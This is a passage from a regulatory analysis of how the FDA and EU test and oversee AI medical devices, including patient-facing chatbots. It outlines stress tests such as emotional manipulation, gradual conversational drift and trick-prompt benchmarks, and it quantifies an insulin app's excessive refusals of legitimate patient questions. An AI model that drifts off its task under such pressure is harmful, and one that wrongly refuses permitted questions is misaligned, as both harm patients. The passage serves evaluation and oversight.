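- emotional manipulation, for example from a frightened patient who says that no doctor is available and begs for advice about a different drug;
- gradual drift, in which a conversation moves from breakfast to weight and then to diet pills, without any single message that looks like a change of subject.

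Tests made up of single questions would miss the drift. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of straying from the task, a test of single replies would measure a rate of 1%, but 18% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one that strayed. The FDA therefore wants assessors to consider whole, realistic conversations.

Excessive refusal would also count as a failure. Otherwise a company could get a perfect score with a device that refused everything. Suppose an insulin app receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are outside its task. It correctly declines 95% of those and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. The app then answers 10 messages outside its task and refuses 490 proper questions, so nearly three quarters of its refusals are mistakes.

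Wrongly blocking a patient's message can do harm. If the app mistakes the word "dizzy" for a request for a diagnosis and stops a patient from reporting a reading, the patient may give up on the app or ask a general chatbot that the FDA doesn't regulate. A stricter filter lets through fewer requests that it should block but also blocks more legitimate messages, just as moving a test's threshold trades sensitivity for specificity. Buyers therefore need both error rates, measured with the same settings.

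Refusing is also sometimes the wrong way to stay within scope. If a patient tells an insulin app about crushing chest pain, a reply that it can only discuss insulin would be dangerous. The app should tell the patient to call an ambulance, without offering a diagnosis. UpDoc's lock for unlisted symptoms has roughly this effect, if the model recognises the symptom.

The boundary of the task is unclear. Whether someone on insulin should eat before bed, for example, is a question about both insulin and diet. A company that tests only requests that are obviously outside the task, such as help with a tax return, could score well without learning how its device handles the questions patients actually ask. Clinicians could label a sample of real messages as inside or outside the task, and the company could report results separately for the messages on which the clinicians disagreed.

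Innolitics welcomes shared benchmarks because they would let reviewers compare devices directly. But the FDA notes that public benchmarks suffer from contamination, and a developer could train a model to refuse a published list of trick prompts without making it resistant to new ones. KataGo's training against the ring attack failed in much the same way. A hidden set of prompts would help, especially if testers could also adapt their attacks to each device.

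### Does competence generalise?

Companies, clinicians, patients and others sent the FDA more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The most important objection on how far a test result extends came from the Chamber, which rejects the idea of general "competency" and wants companies to demonstrate performance on defined tasks under the conditions of intended use.

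The Chamber has a good case against relying too heavily on the comparison with doctors. An examiner can assume that a candidate who diagnoses pneumonia correctly also understands that patients shouldn't drink bleach. Results from KataGo and the fine-tuned language models showed that such assumptions aren't justified for AI systems, so a high average over ten elements would not show that a device is competent at an eleventh.

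But testing only the intended task would repeat the gap in the UpDoc documents. Patients don't know where the intended use ends, and the device has to reply to whatever they ask. The FDA's proposal is best read as a list of specific behaviours to test, some outside the medical task, each with its own result. The Chamber's own suggestions include recognising when a patient needs urgent help, so the two sides may disagree less than the argument about the word "competency" suggests.

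Lenz (2026) makes a different criticism in *Regulating a Moving Target*, that the benchmarking and clinical confirmation largely repeat the verification and validation device makers already do. That is true of the general method, but tests of manipulation, drift and excessive refusal would be new to most device makers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers also question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

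### Five ways to confirm the results

Good benchmark scores might not carry over to real patients, so the FDA would also want clinical confirmation. It suggests five methods, in order of increasing rigour. A company could run the device on stored messages from real patients, run it silently alongside normal care, test it with trained actors playing patients, or ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases. The fifth method is a prospective study, sometimes randomised, which the FDA might not require for every device.

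The first two methods are less useful for conversations than they were for X-rays or sepsis scores, because what a patient says next depends on the last reply. If the nurse in a stored conversation asked about dizziness but the device would have asked about food, the patient's recorded answer doesn't fit the device's question. Silent running has the same limitation, because patients can't respond to messages they never see. Both methods can test whether a device extracts the right data from a message, but not whether it stays on its task for 20 replies. The Chamber asks the FDA for examples of when silent running would provide reliable evidence, and a chatbot for patients would be a good one to include.

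Actors can respond to the device and safely pretend to have a heart attack, but they tend to describe symptoms more clearly than someone confused by low blood sugar. So a supervised prospective study would be hard to replace for a high-risk device that talks directly to patients.

### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring after it

The most consequential proposal is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after it goes on sale. The company could repeat the benchmark tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and check for drift. The FDA also asks whether AI supervisors could do some of this work.

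Innolitics argues strongly for the trade, which its representative proposed at an FDA meeting in November 2024. A study before approval tests one version on one group of patients, often months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers the patients who actually use the device and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy would gain if more such devices went to the FDA, but its argument is sound, though incomplete. Epic's sepsis model and the Scottish mammography software both had faults that earlier tests had not revealed.

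The weakness of the trade is that patients can receive dangerous replies while the monitoring is still collecting evidence. Suppose patients have 10,000 conversations a month with a device, and one in 5,000 contains a dangerous reply. If clinicians review a random 200 conversations each month, they will take about two years on average to find a dangerous reply, and by then about 50 patients will have received one. Clinicians would find one sooner by reviewing conversations that mention alarming symptoms, if the dangerous replies occur there.

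An automated benchmark could run 15,000 simulated conversations before launch. If the simulations resemble real use, that gives a 95% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 5,000 conversations. The cost argument therefore applies mainly to clinical studies and gives little reason to cut back on benchmarking. Accepting less testing before launch in exchange for monitoring afterwards makes most sense for devices whose errors are frequent enough to detect quickly and mild enough to correct. It would also require a rule, set before approval, for when the company has to withdraw the device.

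The FDA is already trying a version of this trade in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts selected companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring because current standards are "still looser than they should be". She added that, in her experience, sellers do not always keep their products working well. This is a reason for more monitoring, but also for caution about approving devices on the promise of later monitoring.

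### When the supplier changes the model

Many device makers rent a foundation model from another company, which can update it at any time. An update may change the device's behaviour even though the device maker's own engineers have done nothing. The FDA asks for advice on how to control such changes, and one suggestion in its paper is to repeat the original benchmark tests on the changed device.

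Innolitics advises companies to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of updates. It has also proposed repeating a performance test every night. If a device normally misrecords 10 of 1,000 test messages and an update raises that to 30, the company would notice the next morning. A rise from one error to three would be hard to distinguish from chance, particularly because language models can give different answers to the same message. A nightly test would need many more messages to detect a rise in the most dangerous kinds of error.

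The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a model's developer would confidentially describe the model's architecture, training data sources and known failures in health care, along with the developer's commitments to announce updates. A device maker could refer to the file in its application without seeing the contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to drug regulation, in which the maker of a gel capsule can disclose the capsule's ingredients to the FDA but not to the drug company. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

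A capsule maker has a strong reason to cooperate, because drug companies are its customers. For a developer with hundreds of millions of users, medical devices may be a tiny part of the business, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Device makers could create an incentive by choosing suppliers that submit a file. But even a complete file would only describe the model, and two versions of a model with similar descriptions and scores can behave differently inside the same device.

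Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because those companies are best placed to evaluate them. That is fair to doctors, who can't tell from the screen that the model changed overnight, but the device maker and its model supplier must still settle responsibility between themselves. In an app designed like UpDoc's, an update to the language model wouldn't change the dosing rules, but the new version might no longer recognise "a bit wobbly" as a symptom. The device maker should test for such failures before each update reaches patients, or every night if the supplier won't announce updates.

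## What US and European regulators require

Both the United States and the European Union require a device's maker to have evidence for what it claims the device does, but not for everything the device might do. The maker has to go back to a regulator or certifier if it expands that claim or if a change could make the device less safe. For example, if an update might stop an insulin app from recognising a symptom, whether the maker needs new permission depends largely on what it claims the app does.

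### Equivalence to an older device

Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 691 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Of these, 668 went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device can be substantially equivalent to its predicate only if it has the same intended use. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or its maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A program that finds lung nodules with a new kind of network can therefore be substantially equivalent to an older program that finds them by another method.

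The FDA's decision on Saige-Dx, breast-imaging software from DeepHealth, covers only the stated use. In June 2026 the agency found the software equivalent to its predicates "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure" (FDA, 2026).

A maker doesn't always need to test its device on patients or their images. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 23% of the devices it examined had no clinical testing and relied on similarity to a predicate, while 69% had a retrospective analysis and 9% had a formal trial. Similarity may be enough for software that measures an angle between two bones, because an engineer can check the result by measuring the angle directly. Similarity is weaker support for a new network that detects disease, because two networks with equal scores can behave differently on unfamiliar images.

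### Subgroups, sites and labels

Some types of device face stricter rules. The federal regulation covering Saige-Dx requires a test set with enough cases from important groups, including patients with other diseases and images taken in different ways, to estimate performance in each. The label must describe the intended patients, warn of situations in which the software may fail, and summarise how results vary with factors such as demographics and imaging equipment. These requirements are special controls, so they are as binding as those for IDx-DR.

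The FDA also recommends that test data come from several sites that did not supply the training data. This is only advice, because "should" in the agency's guidance means suggested but not required. Clearance applies nationwide, and no general rule requires a hospital to test a device on its own patients before using it.

Hospitals can seldom check the evidence on subgroups and sites, because they have only the public summaries to go on. For the 691 devices, these summaries gave the study sites in 127 cases and the participants' demographics in 31. The FDA may have seen more than it published, so the gaps don't prove makers skipped the tests, but they do make it hard for a hospital to tell whether the study's patients resemble its own.

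The studies were also often too small to measure performance in subgroups with much precision. The median sample size was 300 among the summaries that reported one. A group that makes up a tenth of 300 participants has 30 people. If ten of them have the disease and the software detects nine, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group runs from about 55% to almost 100%.

### When the claim widens

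US regulations require a new 510(k) submission for a major change in a cleared device's intended use, or for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If no predicate has the wider use, the maker needs De Novo authorisation or premarket approval. For example, the maker of IDx-DR could not add glaucoma to its claims based on its retinopathy trial.

A device can also gain an ability that its maker did not plan. The FDA (2024) gives the hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The maker retrains it to improve its sensitivity. The sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same, but the software can now also predict instability before it begins. The maker would need a new submission to advertise this ability, because there is no agreed way to test such predictions.

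Makers often widen the uses of their authorised devices. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 authorisations between April and June 2026. Twelve were Special 510(k)s, a quicker route for changes to a maker's own device, and the changes included new outputs and new patient populations.

These rules bind the manufacturer but do not restrict how doctors use the device. A 1997 provision of the Act bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. Using a device outside its authorised purpose is called off-label use. For example, a radiologist could run chest X-ray software intended for adults on a 15-year-old's image, although the company could not promote it for children.

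Doctors need this freedom because trials leave out many of the people they treat. But a doctor may be unable to tell whether an AI system's output is reliable for an unusual patient. The risk is smaller if a radiologist also reads the image than if the software makes the diagnosis alone. A hospital can set stricter rules for its staff, and a manufacturer can build some limits into the product, such as rejecting images of patients whose recorded age is under 18.

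### Changes approved in advance

In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

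The agency recommends that a plan describe each change, set out how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the new version, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes separately and together. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and does not release a version that fails.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that flags chest X-rays on which a feeding tube may be in the wrong place. The maker's plan covers retraining the software to raise sensitivity and extending it to more X-ray machines. The maker follows the protocol, sensitivity improves, and performance is statistically equivalent on the new and old machines, so the maker can release the update without a new submission. The maker then uses the same images to train the software to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The plan does not include this change,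 so the maker must file a new submission.

A maker can also lose the benefit of a plan by departing from the agreed method. In another example, a company retrains ventilator software for a patient group named in its plan, but needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The FDA says a device that deviates from its plan would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the agency could seek a seizure or an injunction.

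Small losses can add up over any series of updates. If each version could be two percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could take a device from 90% to 80%. The FDA therefore recommends comparing every new version with both the original and the version just before it. When another company uses the device as a predicate, the law also requires that company to compare its own device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

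Most makers of AI devices don't use a plan, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. In Innolitics' count for the second quarter of 2026, 12 of the 86 records mentioned one. A plan helps only with changes that a company can foresee and knows how to test. For instance, the maker of a product like Mia could get advance approval to reset the product's threshold after an X-ray machine's software changes. But the maker would have to anticipate that such an upgrade might matter, and someone would still have to notice it.

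### A draft guidance and the law behind it

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (draft, January 2025) is guidance on what makers should submit and how they should manage a device throughout its life. HLC's *AI as health care* lists the draft's main themes as a clear account of the model's architecture, tests on representative populations, early attention to bias, and monitoring for problems such as drift. The draft also includes a sample model card, which is a short standard description of a model and its test results.

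The guidance was still a draft in early October 2026. It was on the FDA's second-priority list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now on the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. That list also includes a draft guidance on generative AI.

Even the final version will be a set of recommendations. The table shows how this differs from the rules that already bind makers.

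| What a maker does | Legal status |
|---|---|
| Shows equivalence for the stated use (510(k) devices) | Required by statute |
| Makes a new submission for a major change in intended use | Required by regulation |
| Meets the special controls for its type of device | Required by regulation |
| Tests at sites that did not supply training data | Recommended, unless a special control requires it |
| Publishes a model card | Recommended in a draft |

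Companies still have a strong reason to follow FDA guidance. A reviewer can ask for more data and refuse clearance if the company has not shown equivalence, so a company that uses another method has to convince the reviewer that the method works.

The law requires less of makers once a device is on sale. They must report certain injuries and malfunctions and maintain a quality system, but they have no general duty to measure the device's accuracy at regular intervals. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the regulatory system evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same.

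Special controls can require makers of a particular type of device to have a plan for managing its performance after launch. FDA slides on generative AI give the example of software that assesses the risk of sepsis. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices in use. Meanwhile, the agency's contract with ECRI relies on volunteer hospitals.

### Three devices with evidence on patient outcomes

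Lunde's August 2026 review in *PLOS Digital Health* criticises the US system, having found registered prospective trials for only 34 of 1,357 AI devices. Three devices had a trial that assessed outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

The review combined the FDA's list of AI devices with a catalogue from the American College of Radiology. Software then collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public 510(k) summaries, and reviewers checked the matches by hand. The primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit in 28 of the 34 trials, and a process measure such as workflow in three. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants. Four were retrospective, so the count of 34 prospective trials is slightly too high.

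In another way, the figure is probably too low. The 34 trials include only those whose registration numbers appeared in an FDA summary, which could easily leave out a study that began after clearance or took place abroad, as MASAI did. The review found trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices, and the true number may well be higher. It also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show that AI devices have less evidence than other diagnostic equipment.

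Defenders of the system can reply that clearance was never meant to prove better outcomes. The law requires a 510(k) device to be as safe and effective as its predicate for the same use. A diagnostic test also affects survival only through what doctors do with the result, so a trial would have to detect an indirect effect. If software reduced deaths from 2% to 1.8% of patients, a trial would need about 73,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the maker would probably have replaced the software before the trial ended.

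This argument is a good answer to the charge that the FDA breaks its own rules. Requiring a mortality trial for every program that measures a bone would also be wasteful. But the argument is less persuasive for software that decides who sees a doctor, or whose alerts change treatment, because good accuracy figures may not lead to better care. It also does not justify a hospital's treating "FDA-cleared" as proof that a product helps patients.

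Lunde proposes prospective studies of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, followed by outcome trials of at least 2,000. The smaller studies would clearly improve on many current ones, and most companies could afford them for an important product. But 2,000 people are too few to detect most effects on survival. With 1,000 people in each group and a death rate of 2% without the software, the software would have to cut that rate to about 0.6% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. More common outcomes, such as late diagnoses or unnecessary biopsies, would be more realistic targets.

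### A foundation model cleared for listed findings

A foundation model is trained on a broad collection of data so that developers can adapt it to many tasks. In September 2026 the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to Chest XRay, software that DeepHealth had derived from such a model. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports that it helps doctors detect and locate abnormalities, including:

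- lung nodules;
- abnormalities of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs;
- consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces in the lung;
- pneumothorax.

The software assists a doctor who also reads the X-ray. Its clearance covers only the findings listed in its indications for use, even if the underlying model could learn to recognise others. If DeepHealth adapted the model to detect an unlisted bone disease, it would have to seek authorisation for that use. The doctor still has to look for any findings not listed.

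The evidence for a similar product, Qure.ai's qXR-Detect, illustrates what such a clearance involves. Innolitics reports that Qure.ai trained it on about 2.5 million chest X-rays from the United States, the EU, India, Vietnam and Brazil, then tested it on scans from 40 US states. In a separate study, 18 doctors read 301 cases with and without the software, and their AUC rose from 0.847 without it to 0.872 with it. This is direct evidence of a modest improvement in readings. Hall (2026) reports in *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai* that the clearance also includes a change control plan.

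Separate results for each finding don't show how often the software raises a false alarm overall. If it checks for eight findings and correctly leaves 95% of normal X-rays unflagged for each, it could raise at least one false alarm on 34% of normal X-rays. That figure assumes errors are independent, and the real one would be lower if errors cluster on the same difficult images, as they probably do, but a buyer should ask for the overall rate.

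If DeepHealth retrained the shared foundation model to improve nodule detection, performance on pneumothorax could change too, so the company would need to retest every finding on the list.

Buyers can't always tell which products contain a foundation model. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* gives the example of Aidoc's rib fracture software. Aidoc announced that its own foundation model powered the product, but the FDA summary mentioned only "deep learning". This matters little for equivalence, but it matters more to a hospital that buys two products to check one against the other, because products built on the same model may make the same mistakes.

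### Two European laws for one device

In the EU, chest X-ray software comes under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021. The MDR requires most diagnostic software to have a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that national authorities designate to assess products. From August 2028, chest X-ray software will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An AI device that needs a notified body's certificate counts as high-risk under the Act, whatever its error rate.

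The maker should not need two separate approvals. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that where the procedures overlap, the maker follows the one in its sector's law. For a medical device, the notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the MDR assessment.

Both laws start from the intended purpose that the maker states in its instructions, promotional material and technical documents. The MDR requires clinical evidence for that purpose. A maker can use data from an equivalent device, but only if it shows that the two devices are clinically and technically alike and that it has sufficient access to the other device's data. A competitor's evidence is therefore usually harder to use than in the United States, where a competitor's cleared device can serve as the predicate.

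**Reasonably foreseeable misuse** is use outside the intended purpose that the maker could expect from ordinary human behaviour. Both laws require the maker to assess the resulting risks and reduce them. For example, a maker of eye screening software could foresee that a clinic would test someone with an excluded eye disease, and could add a question about it before the test. The requirement covers use beyond the validated task, but it doesn't oblige the maker to prove that the software can detect glaucoma. The AI Act's tests still measure whether a system performs consistently for its intended purpose.

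The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and the instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the maker measured it. The Act sets no minimum sensitivity, because a suitable figure for a cancer test would be wrong for an insulin calculator. Training and test data must take account of the places and conditions in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. Makers must also address errors in the input, deliberate attacks and, for systems that keep learning, feedback from their own outputs. The AI Act is more explicit than the MDR on these points, but notified bodies will need technical standards to apply its requirements consistently.

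Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the maker planned and the original assessment covered are exempt, much as they are under a US change control plan. Under the MDR, makers generally have to clear significant changes with the notified body. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the maker's duties under the AI Act. This could affect hospitals that retrain a sepsis model locally, unless the maker has planned for the retraining.

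**Post-market monitoring.** The MDR requires makers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance and safety for as long as it is in use. For most diagnostic software, they must also write a safety report every one or two years. The AI Act adds a duty to check that the system continues to meet its requirements, and makers can combine the two monitoring plans. On paper, these requirements are stronger than the general US rules. But neither law specifies how many cases a maker must recheck, and a maker that only counts complaints would miss most of the cancers its software overlooked.

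The AI Act will also require hospitals to take measures to ensure that they use a high-risk system according to its instructions, and to monitor how it works. European hospitals will therefore have less freedom than American ones to routinely use AI devices off-label. It is not yet clear how strictly authorities will apply this to a doctor's decision about a single patient.

### The new dates

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026 and postpones these requirements. It sets two dates:

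- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already come under EU safety laws, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. These products include medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.

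The earlier date therefore applies to software that ranks job applicants, and the later one to breast screening software. Neither would normally apply to a weather model or a Go program. DLA Piper's analysis of the proposal, *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and slow progress in designating notified bodies.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements generally apply to systems already on the market only after a significant change in design. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the cut-off for existing systems has moved to the new dates. A company that starts selling X-ray software in early 2028 and doesn't change its design could still be selling it in 2030 without having to meet the Act's accuracy and robustness rules, though the MDR would apply throughout. The exemption gives the company a reason to delay a redesign, even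 one that would improve the software.

### Five changes under both regimes

The table compares the two regimes for a typical AI medical device. The European column combines the MDR with the parts of the AI Act that will apply from August 2028.

| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| New site | No new submission, and no general duty to test locally | No new certificate. The maker's data must suit the intended settings, and the hospital must monitor use |
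| New population | The maker needs a new submission to claim a population outside the indications. Doctors may use the device off-label | The maker needs clinical evidence and usually a further assessment. Hospitals must follow the instructions |
| New equipment | A new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it | A further assessment if the change is significant, unless the original assessment covered it |
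| Model update | The same test as for new equipment. Minor updates need only internal records | The same test as for new equipment. A hospital that substantially modifies the model takes on the maker's duties |
| Behaviour outside the task | Mostly warnings and limits on what the maker may claim. Special controls can require more | The maker must assess and reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse, but need not prove accuracy on other tasks |
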